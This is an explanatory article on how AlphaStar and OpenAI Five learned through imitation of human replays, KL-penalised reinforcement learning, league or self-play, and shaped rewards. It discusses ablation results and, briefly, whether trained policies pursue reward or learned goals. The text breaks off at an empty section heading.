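# How imitation, league training and reward shaping produced AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

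## What were AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, and what does it mean to ask where their behaviour came from?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are programs that learned to play competitive video games against professional players. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2. Both are neural networks that trained during 2018 and 2019 by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts to score higher.

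AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from recorded games, then improved by playing against a population of other agents. OpenAI Five began with random parameters and did not imitate human players, but its designers wrote a reward that gave credit for things like gold and destroyed towers as well as for winning. Writers on AI safety cite both systems when they argue about whether reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue a single goal. The difference in training matters to that argument because a skilful move may come as much from human examples, or from the opponents an agent happened to face, as from the reward.

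### The two games

StarCraft II, by Blizzard Entertainment, is a two-player war game played in real time, without turns. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and begins with a home base and a dozen workers. The workers mine resources, which the player spends on buildings, soldiers and research. The player also sends scouts to find out what the opponent is doing, and may end up commanding hundreds of units at once. A player who loses all their buildings loses the game, which usually lasts about ten minutes. Players see only what lies near their own units and buildings, and get full detail only for the part of the map on screen. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and a game takes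 thousands of steps.

Random play almost never finds a good plan in such a space. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the system's builders, gives the example of the Banshee, a flying unit that can raid a poorly defended base. To profit from it, a player must notice that the opponent lacks defences, put up the right series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research the cloak that makes it invisible, and steer it in and out at the right moments. An attempt with any step missing is worse than no attempt, so feedback from results pushes a learner away from the plan long before completing it.

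Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, sets two teams of five against each other on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march in streams toward the enemy base. Heroes kill creeps for gold and experience, buy items, ambush enemy heroes and knock down towers. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and fog hides everything outside the view of a team's own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions a game, and that it chose each time among 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero.

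Pressing buttons at random also fails in Dota 2. OpenAI (2018) reported that in the first training games, the heroes walked aimlessly around the map. Agents can also learn habits early in training that hurt them later. Roshan is a powerful neutral monster, worth killing for a team that is strong enough. Berner and colleagues found that their agents met Roshan while they were weak, learned to avoid it, and would have kept avoiding it once they were strong.

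### How such an agent learns

The trained network is a policy, a rule that turns everything the agent has observed so far into probabilities over actions. If the agent faces an enemy squad, the policy might give attacking a probability of 70 per cent and retreating 30 per cent, and the program then picks one at random using those probabilities.

A reward is a number that the training system assigns to what happens in a game. AlphaStar received its main reward once a game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Designers can also discount rewards, so that they count for less the later they come. AlphaStar's reward for winning had no discount, but Berner and colleagues multiplied OpenAI Five's future rewards by a factor γ, just below 1, for every step of delay. They described the effect by a horizon H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds of game time between decisions. A reward one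 horizon away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The team lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training, so even at the end a victory half an hour away counted for only about 12 per cent of an immediate one.

When the reward comes late, the learning algorithm has to work out which of thousands of actions deserved the credit. A value function helps. It is a forecast, trained alongside the policy, of how much reward is still to come. Suppose AlphaStar's value function stands at +0.4, which (ignoring draws) amounts to a 70 per cent chance of winning. The agent attacks and goes on to win, for a reward of +1. The result beat the forecast by 0.6, so the algorithm makes attacking a little more probable in situations like that one. Had the agent lost, the result would have fallen 1.4 short and attacking would have become less probable. This is policy-gradient learning.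 In the basic form that Choi gives, each update moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

∇θ log πθ(a | h) × (R − V)

where πθ(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h, R is the reward that followed and V is the forecast. A single game is mostly noise, since good moves occur in lost games and bad ones in won games. Over very many games, the actions that tend to come before better-than-expected results gain probability. Both systems used elaborated versions of this scheme. OpenAI Five's was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which restrains how far any one update moves the policy.

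Imitation learning needs no reward. The training system feeds the network a moment from a recorded human game and raises the probability of whatever the human did next. DeepMind measured the error by KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities p and q using the sum Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two are the same and grows as they differ more. If the human attacked and the network had given attacking a probability of 25 per cent, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. At 50 per cent it falls to 0.69.

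Training can use the same measure to keep a network close to an earlier version of itself. Suppose the supervised agent, which is AlphaStar after imitation and before any reinforcement learning, splits evenly between attack and retreat. A later policy that splits 60–40 has a divergence from it of 0.02, and one that splits 90–10 has a divergence of 0.37. Throughout reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was penalised for this kind of divergence through a term called the KL penalty.

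Both games also need an opponent. In self-play, the agent plays current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But it can end up cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If the agent favours rock, its successor learns paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. AlphaStar trained in a league, a population of learning agents and frozen past copies.

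Rating systems turn wins and losses into a scale on which the gap between two players predicts who will win. The best known is Elo, which is used in chess, and Blizzard's Match Making Rating (MMR) works in a similar way. In the model that Vinyals and colleagues took from Blizzard, a player who leads by d points wins with probability of about Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 100 points gives a 57 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 568 points gives 84 per cent. For experiments among their own agents they used Elo, with a simple bot rated 0, and those ratings do not convert to MMR. OpenAI used a third system, TrueSkill, with random play rated 0. A TrueSkill lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 per cent of games. A hand-written bot that could defeat beginners scored around 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254.

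### Results and restrictions

AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's public matchmaking service, under anonymous accounts and against people who had opted in to the experiment. The final version, AlphaStar Final, earned ratings of 6,275 MMR as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues report that it ranked above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players active on the European server, and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. Blizzard's model predicts that a player with its Protoss rating would beat one with its Zerg rating about 78 per cent of the time. AlphaStar Final played only 30 games per race, and its opponents did not know whom they faced, so the ratings do not measure how it would have done against someone who had studied it.

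OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match on 13 April 2019. Later that month OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent of them, losing 42. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent.

AlphaStar's 99.8 per cent is a rank among active players, while OpenAI Five's 99.4 per cent is the share of games it won against whoever signed up, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Both Berner and colleagues and Vinyals and colleagues write in places of 99.4 per cent of *players*, rather than games.

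The restrictions also differed in kind. AlphaStar's limited how the program saw and acted, and left the game almost unchanged. It had to move a camera around the map as people do, and it could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It reacted about 110 milliseconds after each observation and chose in advance when to observe again, on average 370 milliseconds later. It played on four of the seven maps then in rotation. It kept some advantages, such as being able to select units anywhere on the map. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player and a co-author of the paper, judged the conditions fair. An earlier version had beaten him and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 10–0 in December 2018, but it didn't have to use the camera, had a looser limit on actions, and played only one race on one map.

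OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2. Both sides chose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes and did without the items that let a player control several units at once. In its announcement of the win over OG, OpenAI (2019) said that the team had trained with pools of up to 25 heroes. The program's play with the added heroes reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players and was not improving fast enough to reach professional standard in time. Hand-written scripts also made some of the program's decisions, including what to buy. But the network had the advantage of receiving all visible information at every step, while a human has to click around the map and through menus to find it. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in simple laboratory tests.

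| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | 971,000 replays to imitate; a KL penalty and sampled human strategies during reinforcement learning | No gameplay data, except statistics on which items people buy, for varying the training games |
| Reward | Win, draw or loss, plus a pseudo-reward for following a sampled human strategy | Winning plus some twenty other events, partly shared among teammates |
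| Opponents | A league of 12 learning agents and almost 900 saved players | Its latest self (80%) and past selves (20%) |
| Hand-written parts | The limit on actions; the choice of what counts as a strategy | The reward weights; scripts for items, the order of abilities and the courier that carries items |
| Compute | 12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, for updating the network only |

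The two compute figures are hard to compare because they cover different work. DeepMind's figure is about 16,900 days of work by a TPU, Google's own AI processor, and includes both playing the games and learning from them. OpenAI's figure covers only updating the network. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so OpenAI's figure is about 6.7 × 10²² operations, the same figure that the research group Epoch AI lists. These updates made up only about 30 per cent of the cost of running the system. Most of the rest went on simulating games, 45,000 years of them by OpenAI's count, and on running the policy inside them.

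Not all of that computation was necessary for the final skill. The team had kept a single training run going for ten months while the game, the network and the code changed. Afterwards, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, in the final set-up. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the original.

### Strength, style and aim

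"Where did the behaviour come from?" combines several questions that need different evidence. One is what made the agents strong, as measured by their ratings. Researchers test this with ablations, experiments that remove or change one ingredient and measure the effect on the agent's skill. Repeating a full training run takes a great deal of computation, so both teams ran smaller experiments. DeepMind ran most of its ablations on one map with Protoss on both sides. OpenAI ran many of its ablations for about a week, with batches of data an eighth the size of Rerun's. Such short runs may not show whether an ingredient that matters in the first week still matters in the tenth month.

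Equally strong players can have very different habits, so explaining why the agents played well does not explain why they played as they did. Resemblance to human play is poor evidence of whether an agent learned from people. AlphaStar did learn from people, yet the professional Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, quoted by DeepMind, found its strategies and style "entirely its own". OpenAI Five copied no one, but after several days of training it had arrived at what OpenAI called basic human strategies. Some strategies are good enough that any competent learner may find them.

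The hardest question is what goal, if any, the finished networks learned. Answering it requires distinguishing a learned goal from the training objective, which is the quantity the learning algorithm pushes up. Neither system's training objective was simply to win. AlphaStar's combined the match result with the pseudo-reward, the KL penalty and a bonus for keeping its choices varied. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues wanted a policy with the best possible chance of beating professionals, but they acknowledge that in practice they maximised a reward that included other signals.

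The learned goal is whatever the trained policy itself steers towards, and the policy may not have one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls the learning algorithm that produces the network the base optimiser. The network is itself an optimiser, called a mesa-optimiser, only if it searches through possible plans according to some objective of its own. It could instead be a large collection of habits that survived training because they tended to precede reward. *Utility ≠ Reward* makes the same distinction between a system that training has optimised and a system that optimises.

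Even a policy that pursues a goal may pursue the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that training a model on an objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective rather than some proxy. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further, arguing that policies trained with policy-gradient methods, including PPO, do not in general come to aim at reward.

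The update rule above makes that claim less odd than it sounds. Reward enters the rule as a multiplier on a change to the parameters. Neither team lists reward among its policy's inputs, which are things like health, positions and resources. This does not settle the issue, because gold is among OpenAI Five's inputs and gaining gold increased its reward. A policy could therefore come to track something close to its reward without receiving the reward itself as an input.

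Watching ordinary games seldom shows which kind of policy an agent has learned. If one of OpenAI Five's heroes attacks a tower, its policy might aim at victory, aim at reward (the agent was rewarded for destroying towers), or just have a habit of hitting towers when no enemy is near. Berner and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked whether their agent plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. Telling such policies apart takes either a situation in which they would act differently or a look inside the network.

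Strong play does not show where an agent's behaviour came from either. AlphaStar's supervised agent had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of human players, though it was never rewarded for winning. It was trained only to predict what people do, and the last stage of that training used games that strong players had won.

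## How did AlphaStar learn from human replays, and how did that learning persist under reinforcement learning?

The supervised agent learned from 971,000 public, anonymised replays (recordings of finished games). DeepMind used only games by players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22 per cent, and trained one network for each race. Vinyals and colleagues mainly wanted a policy that captured the variety of human play, because they planned to start reinforcement learning from it and keep using it as a source of ideas.

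### Learning to predict a human player

A StarCraft action has several parts, and the network predicts them one after another. *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019), a set of notes on the published architecture, lists them in order: the type of action, how long to wait before the next one, whether to queue the command behind earlier ones, which units carry it out, and which unit or place to target. Each prediction takes the earlier ones as input. During imitation, the network received the human's real action type before it predicted the rest. If the player attacked when the network had predicted a retreat, the network could still learn which units the player sent and where. Because the waiting time is one of the parts, the network also learned how quickly people act.

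DeepMind also used each replay's record of how the rest of the game went. From each player's side of each game, it extracted a strategy statistic called z, which consists of the build order and cumulative statistics. The build order lists the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them. The cumulative statistics record the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present at any point during the game.

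The network received z as an extra input. Two players in the same position may act differently because one is preparing an early attack and the other a slow build-up. A network that sees only the position has to split its probabilities between their actions. Given z, it can learn which actions belong to which strategy. DeepMind set z to zero 10 per cent of the time, so the same network also learned to play without being given a strategy.

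After this general training, the network went through a shorter round of training on 16,000 games, all won by players rated above 6,200. This raised its win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87 to 96 per cent when both sides played Protoss. Using only winners' games brought results into the training in a crude way, but the network still copied everything the winners did, including any mistakes.

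On Battle.net, the fine-tuned agents earned 3,947 MMR as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg, more than 2,000 points below the players whose replays were used for fine-tuning. A likely reason is that errors in imitation compound. A small mistake leads to a position that good players rarely reach, so the replays contain few examples of how to play it, and the agent then makes a larger mistake. If each decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such a mistake, the chance of at least one is 18 per cent in a game of 200 decisions and 95 per cent in a game of 3,000.

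For this reason, Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, had expected imitation to need far more StarCraft games than Blizzard could supply. He was surprised to learn otherwise when DeepMind presented the earlier version of AlphaStar. He guessed that plain imitation works better than its reputation suggests, and that better data can mask many of its faults.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a later replication of much of AlphaStar at Tencent with far less computation, gives some support to the point about data. The project used 309,571 replays of Zerg against Zerg, and its first imitation agent beat the elite bot in only 68 per cent of games. The team then trained less often on moments when the player did nothing or gave the generic right-click command, and more often on rare abilities. The win rate rose to 85 per cent, and fine-tuning on 1,500 games involving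 very strong players brought it to 90 per cent. Human games are mostly routine, so an agent trained on them in their natural proportions gets few examples of the decisions that distinguish strategies.

### Three ways human play stayed in the training

Human play first influenced reinforcement learning through the agents' starting weights. DeepMind (2019) stated that the league began only with agents trained by supervised learning, not with agents from earlier experiments. Each one could already build every unit in the game.

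During reinforcement learning, however, an agent can lose behaviour it learned from human replays. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that is skilled with ground units but loses when it first tries aircraft. The updates may remove aircraft from its play before it has learned to use them well, and the reward for winning does not bring them back.

The KL penalty countered this loss by pulling the agent back towards the supervised agent at every update. The supervised agent stayed fixed, so throughout training the penalty pulled towards the same behaviour learned from human replays.

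The third route was z, which DeepMind drew at random from the human games during reinforcement learning. It rewarded the main agents, the ones it later tested against people, for following z. For the build order, the pseudo-reward used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into another. If an agent follows a human list of 20 items but adds an extra building at the start, nearly every later item is one place off. The edit distance is still only two, because one item was inserted and one dropped from the end. For the cumulative statistics, the pseudo-reward used Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ between two lists of equal length. If the human's game included Oracles, a Protoss aircraft, and the agent never built one, that counts as one mismatch.

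Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25 per cent of the time, so the agent practised human strategies without having to match every feature of them in every game. In some games it received no z and could choose its own strategy.

The practice affected which situations the agent encountered. An agent with a z full of aircraft had to try aircraft even if it had come to prefer other units, and it then learned how to use them from the reward for winning. DeepMind also trained 17 further strategies by fixing z to hand-picked examples, to test the league against unfamiliar play. These examples included early flying units and a "cannon rush", an attack that uses defensive buildings.

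For the matches against people on Battle.net, DeepMind used the unconditional policy, which receives no z, so AlphaStar Final was not following a human's build order when it reached Grandmaster. Any effect z still had was in the network's weights, because the same network had been trained on the sampled strategies.

### The reward and the updates

DeepMind left the match reward (+1, 0 or −1) undiscounted so that it would reflect the true goal of winning. A win after 25 minutes was worth as much as a win after five, and the agent got no match reward for collecting minerals or killing units. It received separate pseudo-rewards when its play resembled a particular human game.

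The quantity that training minimised, called the loss, was a weighted sum of several terms.

| Term | What it pushes towards | Uses human games? |
|---|---|---|
| Match result, through V-trace and UPGO | Actions that lead to better results than forecast | No |
| Pseudo-rewards | The build order and contents of a sampled human game | Yes, through z |
| KL penalty | The supervised agent's action probabilities | Yes |
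| Entropy term | Probabilities spread more evenly over the actions | No |
| TD(λ) | Accurate forecasts, which the policy updates then use | Only for the forecasts of pseudo-rewards |

The entropy term and the KL penalty both keep the agent trying a range of actions. Entropy is highest when every action is equally likely, so the entropy term also encourages actions that are useless at that moment, as most of StarCraft's actions are, whereas the KL penalty favours actions that a human player might consider.

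V-trace corrects for learning from games played by an older version of the policy. AlphaStar's games ran on separate machines from those that updated its weights, so the policy had usually changed by the time a game reached the learning algorithm. V-trace weights each update by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one, capped at 1. If the older policy attacked with 50 per cent probability and the current one would do so with 25 per cent, the update counts for half.

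The method also multiplies such ratios along a sequence of actions. Fifty steps with a ratio of 0.9 leave a weight of about 0.5 per cent, so later results barely affect how earlier actions are updated. A StarCraft action has many parts, so large mismatches are common even when two actions have the same effect in the game. To reduce this problem, DeepMind treated the action type, the waiting time and the remaining parts as independent and updated them separately.

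DeepMind trained the value functions with TD(λ), which moves each forecast towards a blend of the forecasts made later in the game and the actual result, with λ setting the blend. DeepMind left out the correction for stale data here, which made the forecasts steadier but introduced some bias. The match result and each pseudo-reward had their own value functions, so the forecast of winning stayed separate from the forecast of how closely the agent would match z.

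During training, the value functions also received the opponent's observations, which removed much of the guesswork about hidden armies from their forecasts. In DeepMind's test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82 per cent of games on average, compared with 22 per cent for agents trained without it. The policy never received the opponent's observations, and AlphaStar did not need its value functions when it played.

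The remaining update, UPGO (for "upgoing policy update"), was new. It changes the policy's parameters in the direction

ρₜ × (Gₜ − V(sₜ, z)) × ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ, z)

where sₜ is everything the agent has observed and done by step t, V is the forecast, and ρₜ is the capped ratio described above. This is the basic policy-gradient rule with a different measure of what followed. The return Gₜ has two cases:

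Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, z) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁, z)

Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁, z) otherwise

Here Q is an estimate of how well the game will go after an action. DeepMind computed it as the immediate reward plus the forecast at the next step. The return counts the actual rewards from the game as long as the agent's next action is at least as good as expected. From the first worse-than-expected action onward, it uses the forecast instead.

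For example, a Terran agent prepares a Banshee raid, and its forecast of the game's result rises from +0.1 to +0.3 and then +0.5 as the preparations go well. The agent then flies the Banshee into strong defences, the forecast drops to +0.2, and the agent eventually loses. An update based only on the final result would score the first step of the plan −1 − 0.1 = −1.1, making that step less likely. UPGO instead uses the forecast from just before the blunder and scores the step 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4, making it more likely.

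The agent can therefore keep the good part of a plan while it is still bad at finishing it. Vinyals and colleagues compare this to self-imitation, in which an agent copies its own best past play. The method is biased towards optimism, since an opponent's blunder can make a stretch of play go better than forecast. Still, it helped in their tests against fixed opponents. Agents with V-trace alone won 49 per cent of games on average, adding TD(λ) raised this to 73 per cent, and then adding UPGO raised it to 82 per cent.

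### How the penalty balances human habit against reward

How much human habit survives depends on the weight of the KL penalty, and on its direction. KL divergence is not symmetrical. Write π for the agent's probabilities, human for the supervised agent's, Q(a) for the value of action a, and β for the weight of the penalty. For a single decision, the best policy is the one that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β × (KL divergence)

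If the divergence is KL(π‖human), which sums π(a) log(π(a)/human(a)), the penalty is high when the agent does things that people rarely do. At the optimum, Q(a) − β log(π(a)/human(a)) comes to the same number for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ human(a) · exp(Q(a)/β)

The target policy starts with the probability that a human would choose each option and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the option's value. Penalties of this kind are common in language model training, where RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls this target a "reward-tilted reference".

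If the divergence is KL(human‖π), which sums human(a) log(human(a)/π(a)), the penalty is high when the agent stops doing things that people do. The quantity that comes out equal across actions is now Q(a) + β · human(a)/π(a). Calling it λ (unrelated to the one in TD(λ)) gives

π(a) = β · human(a) / (λ − Q(a))

where λ takes the value, above the highest Q, that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The difference can be large. Suppose a Terran agent chooses between infantry, tanks and Banshees, which the supervised agent picks with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Against the current opponents, infantry has a value of 0, tanks 0.2 and Banshees 0.6. If there are no draws, these values correspond to winning 50, 60 and 80 per cent of games. The weights below are illustrative, not AlphaStar's settings.

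| | Infantry | Tanks | Banshees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| KL(π‖human), β = 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| KL(human‖π), β = 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| KL(π‖human), β = 0.05 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| KL(human‖π), β = 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.91 |

With KL(π‖human) and β = 0.2, the agent builds Banshees twelve times as often as people do, but it still builds tanks, the second-best option, more often. It builds Banshees most often only when β falls below about 0.12. With KL(human‖π), the agent builds Banshees most of the time even at β = 0.2. That penalty lets the agent shift heavily towards a rare option, as long as it still sometimes chooses the common ones.

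At β = 0.05 the two directions also differ in how often they choose infantry, which people choose 70 per cent of the time. Under KL(π‖human) it falls to about one game in 2,300, while under KL(human‖π) it still appears in about one game in 17. More generally, KL(human‖π) guarantees each action a probability of at least β · human(a)/(β + d), where d is how far the action's value lies below that of the best action. Match values run from −1 to +1, so d cannot exceed 2. With β = 0.2, every action therefore keeps at least an eleventh of its human probability. Under KL(π‖human), a gap of 2 cuts an action's odds relative to the best action by a factor of about 22,000.

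Vinyals and colleagues do not state the direction of the KL divergence. They say that they minimise the divergence "between the supervised and current policy", cite work on policy distillation for the method, and elsewhere call it "distillation towards an imitation policy". Policy distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's probabilities, usually by minimising KL(teacher‖student), so the wording suggests KL(human‖π) but does not confirm it. Han and colleagues also describe their version of the penalty as distillation. They explicitly write a separate term, which teaches their agent some basic game rules, as KL(expert‖π).

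KL(human‖π) would also suit DeepMind's stated purpose for the penalty, which was to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* (2019), a paper on learning with a teacher policy, prefers this direction because it is "mean-seeking", meaning that the learner tends to cover everything the teacher does rather than settle on one part of it. Imitation learning uses the same direction. If AlphaStar used it for the KL penalty, the penalty in effect continued the imitation stage on the agent's own games, with the supervised agent in place of the human player.

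Under both formulas, the agent can keep trying a human option while it is still bad at it. Suppose the agent has not yet learned to fly Banshees, and their value is −0.3 instead of 0.6. With β = 0.2, it would still try them about once in 670 games under KL(π‖human) and once in 300 under KL(human‖π). DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at a time for each agent, so dozens of attempts would be under way at any moment. If the agent gets better at flying Banshees, their value rises and it chooses them more often.

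When all the options have the same value, both formulas give back the human probabilities exactly. An agent trained this way could therefore choose a strong plan over a weak one because of the reward, but choose between two equally strong plans based on what people tended to do. This makes the imitation prior more likely to show in a finished agent's style than in its strength.

These formulas are idealisations that consider only one step. In the real system, the value of an action depended on what the agent would do next and which opponents it faced, and both kept changing. The formulas also assume that the probabilities for each situation can be set separately, which a network cannot do, and they leave out the entropy term and the pseudo-rewards. They do match AlphaStar in applying the KL penalty to each decision individually. AlphaStar's penalty was a separate term in the loss, not a deduction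 from the reward, so the value functions did not predict it. The penalty therefore gave the agent no reason to avoid situations where it would later act differently from people.

### Signs of the imitation prior after reinforcement learning

Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its ability to select units anywhere on the map, and they attribute this to the human prior. They did not test that explanation by training an agent without the prior and observing how it selected units. The explanation fits the formulas, since an unusual way of selecting units would have to win noticeably more games to outweigh the KL penalty.

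A small replication, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), comes closer to a test by comparing three StarCraft II agents. The one trained without a KL penalty developed the most unusual strategy, "presumably" because of the penalty's absence. This is weak evidence, because only one agent lacked the penalty and strategies can also differ by chance between training runs.

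The same work points to a practical difficulty with the penalty. AlphaStar and its imitators keep a memory of the game so far, and the supervised agent's predictions depend on that memory. A programmer can give the supervised agent the trained agent's memory, but that memory may drift into a form the supervised agent never learned to use. The alternative is to run the supervised agent throughout the game so that it builds its own memory. Even then, it has to predict what a person would do in positions the trained agent created, some of them far from anything in the replays.

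A KL penalty towards human play can also be used outside training. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applies one while a program searches for its next move, to make its play resemble a person's. For AlphaStar, resembling human play was a way to find strong strategies, and the Battle.net evaluation did not measure how human its play was.

The three mechanisms did not guarantee variety. Han and colleagues first tried to reproduce AlphaStar's set-up, including a small league, the pull towards the supervised agent, and z, while processing data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, their main agent settled within days on one of two early Zerg attacks, and they suspected that it had explored too little. When fewer games are running, the agent makes far fewer attempts at a strategy that the human prior keeps at one game in several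 hundred, so it has less chance to become good enough at that strategy for the results to reinforce it.

They later added a penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the agent, saved about every 12 hours, and the agent improved noticeably faster. This kind of penalty steadies learning without tying the agent to human play, because the copy is updated as the agent changes. AlphaStar's penalty used the same policy, learned from human replays, as its reference for all 44 days of training.

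## How much of AlphaStar's strength came from human play, and was human play needed?

DeepMind measured the value of human data by training versions of AlphaStar without some or all of it. Vinyals and colleagues used their usual ablation set-up, one map with Protoss on both sides, and trained only main agents, with no exploiters to look for weaknesses. Each agent played half its games against itself and half against its past copies, chosen by prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours opponents the agent still struggles to beat. Each run stopped after 10¹⁰ steps, which would take a little over two days at the full system's speed of about 50,000 steps a second. The final agents trained for 44 days.

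### The ablation

The ratings below are on an Elo scale that puts a bot that never acts at 0.

| Player | How it learned | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | Hand-written | 0 |
| No human data | Reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Built-in Very Easy bot | Hand-written | 418 |
| Built-in Elite bot | Hand-written | 603 |
| Supervised agent | Imitation only | 936 |
| Human starting weights | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
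| Starting weights and KL penalty | The same, with a constant pull towards the supervised agent | 1,400 |
| Starting weights, KL penalty and z | The same, with practice at sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data finished below the Very Easy bot. An agent trained only to imitate human play, with no reward for winning, finished more than 300 points above the Elite bot.

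When human play was used only to set the starting weights, reinforcement learning improved on the supervised agent by just 84 points. Keeping human play in the training raised that gain to 604 points over the same number of steps. The KL penalty added 380 points, and z added another 140.

Vinyals and colleagues give two formulas for turning an Elo gap into a win rate, and treat them as roughly equal. An agent 84 points ahead would win 55 to 58 per cent of its games against the weaker one, depending on the formula, and an agent 380 points ahead would win 72 to 83 per cent. The conversion is only approximate. By these formulas, the supervised agent should beat the Elite bot in 70 to 80 per cent of games, but it won at least 87 per cent when DeepMind tested it directly.

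The ratings came from games against a fixed pool of opponents. The pool included the 17 agents with hand-picked human strategies and 40 early Protoss agents from the full league, which had all started from the supervised agent. DeepMind therefore tested the agent that had learned from scratch against opponents shaped by human play. If that agent had developed an unfamiliar but effective style, its rating might have been too low. But this probably does not explain why it rated below the Very Easy bot, because the bot's rating came from the same pool.

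### The same comparison against people

On Battle.net, the supervised agents averaged 3,699 MMR and the final agents about 6,050. Blizzard's model predicts that a player about 2,350 points behind would win fewer than one game in 50,000. An intermediate version, AlphaStar Mid, was in the top 0.5 per cent of players after 27 days in the league. After the remaining 17 days, the final agents were, on average, in the top 0.15 per cent.

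Imitation's share of this success depends on whether it is measured by rank or by rating. Imitation took AlphaStar past 84 per cent of players, which left reinforcement learning only the last 16 per cent to overtake. But reinforcement learning added about a third of the whole human range of ratings, which runs from roughly 0 to 7,000 MMR. The measures differ because most players have middling ratings, so an agent passes many of them on its way to 3,700 MMR and few after that.

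A better imitator did not always become a better final agent. After imitation, the Terran agent was the strongest of the three, 340 rating points ahead of Protoss. Reinforcement learning then raised Protoss by 2,668 points and Terran by 2,101, and Protoss finished first. Each rating is based on only about 30 games, but the gaps are large.

The ladder results show how much reinforcement learning added to human play, but the small ablation is the only direct evidence of what it would have achieved without human play.

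### What the ablation can attribute

The table's gains of 380 points from the KL penalty and 140 from z depend on which ingredients were already present. Suppose that an agent with human starting weights and z, but no KL penalty, would have reached 1,350. (DeepMind reported no such run, so this number is invented.) Adding z first would then have gained 330 points, and adding the KL penalty second only 190, with the same final agent.

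The starting weights, the KL penalty and z can be switched on or off in eight combinations, and the table covers four. Testing an agent with random starting weights and the KL penalty, one of the missing combinations, would be especially useful. It would show whether the agent needed to start from weights trained on human games, or whether the KL penalty could guide it well enough without them.

The KL penalty's constant pull towards an imitator helps an agent explore when the imitator is strong, but can keep the agent weak when it isn't. Han and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in TStarBot-X and concluded that it was holding their main agent back. Their supervised agent was weaker than DeepMind's and sometimes lost to players in Platinum, a middling league. They suspected that its smaller network and narrower set of replays were the cause.

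The short runs make it especially hard to judge the agent with no human data. An agent that begins with random play may barely improve for a long time, then improve quickly once it starts winning through its own efforts. The runs lasted ten billion steps, about a nineteenth of what each agent in the full league processed. The step count also leaves out the imitation training that the agents with human weights had already received.

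DeepMind also built the system around imitation. It chose the parts of the network by how well they performed in supervised learning, and it does not describe using a substitute, such as a shaped reward, in the run without human replays. The rating of 149 is therefore evidence of how well AlphaStar played with its human data removed. A system designed from the start to learn without human data might have done better.

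Finally, since Elo measures only strength, the 140 points that z added give no indication of how much it changed the agent's strategies.

### How far replays alone can go

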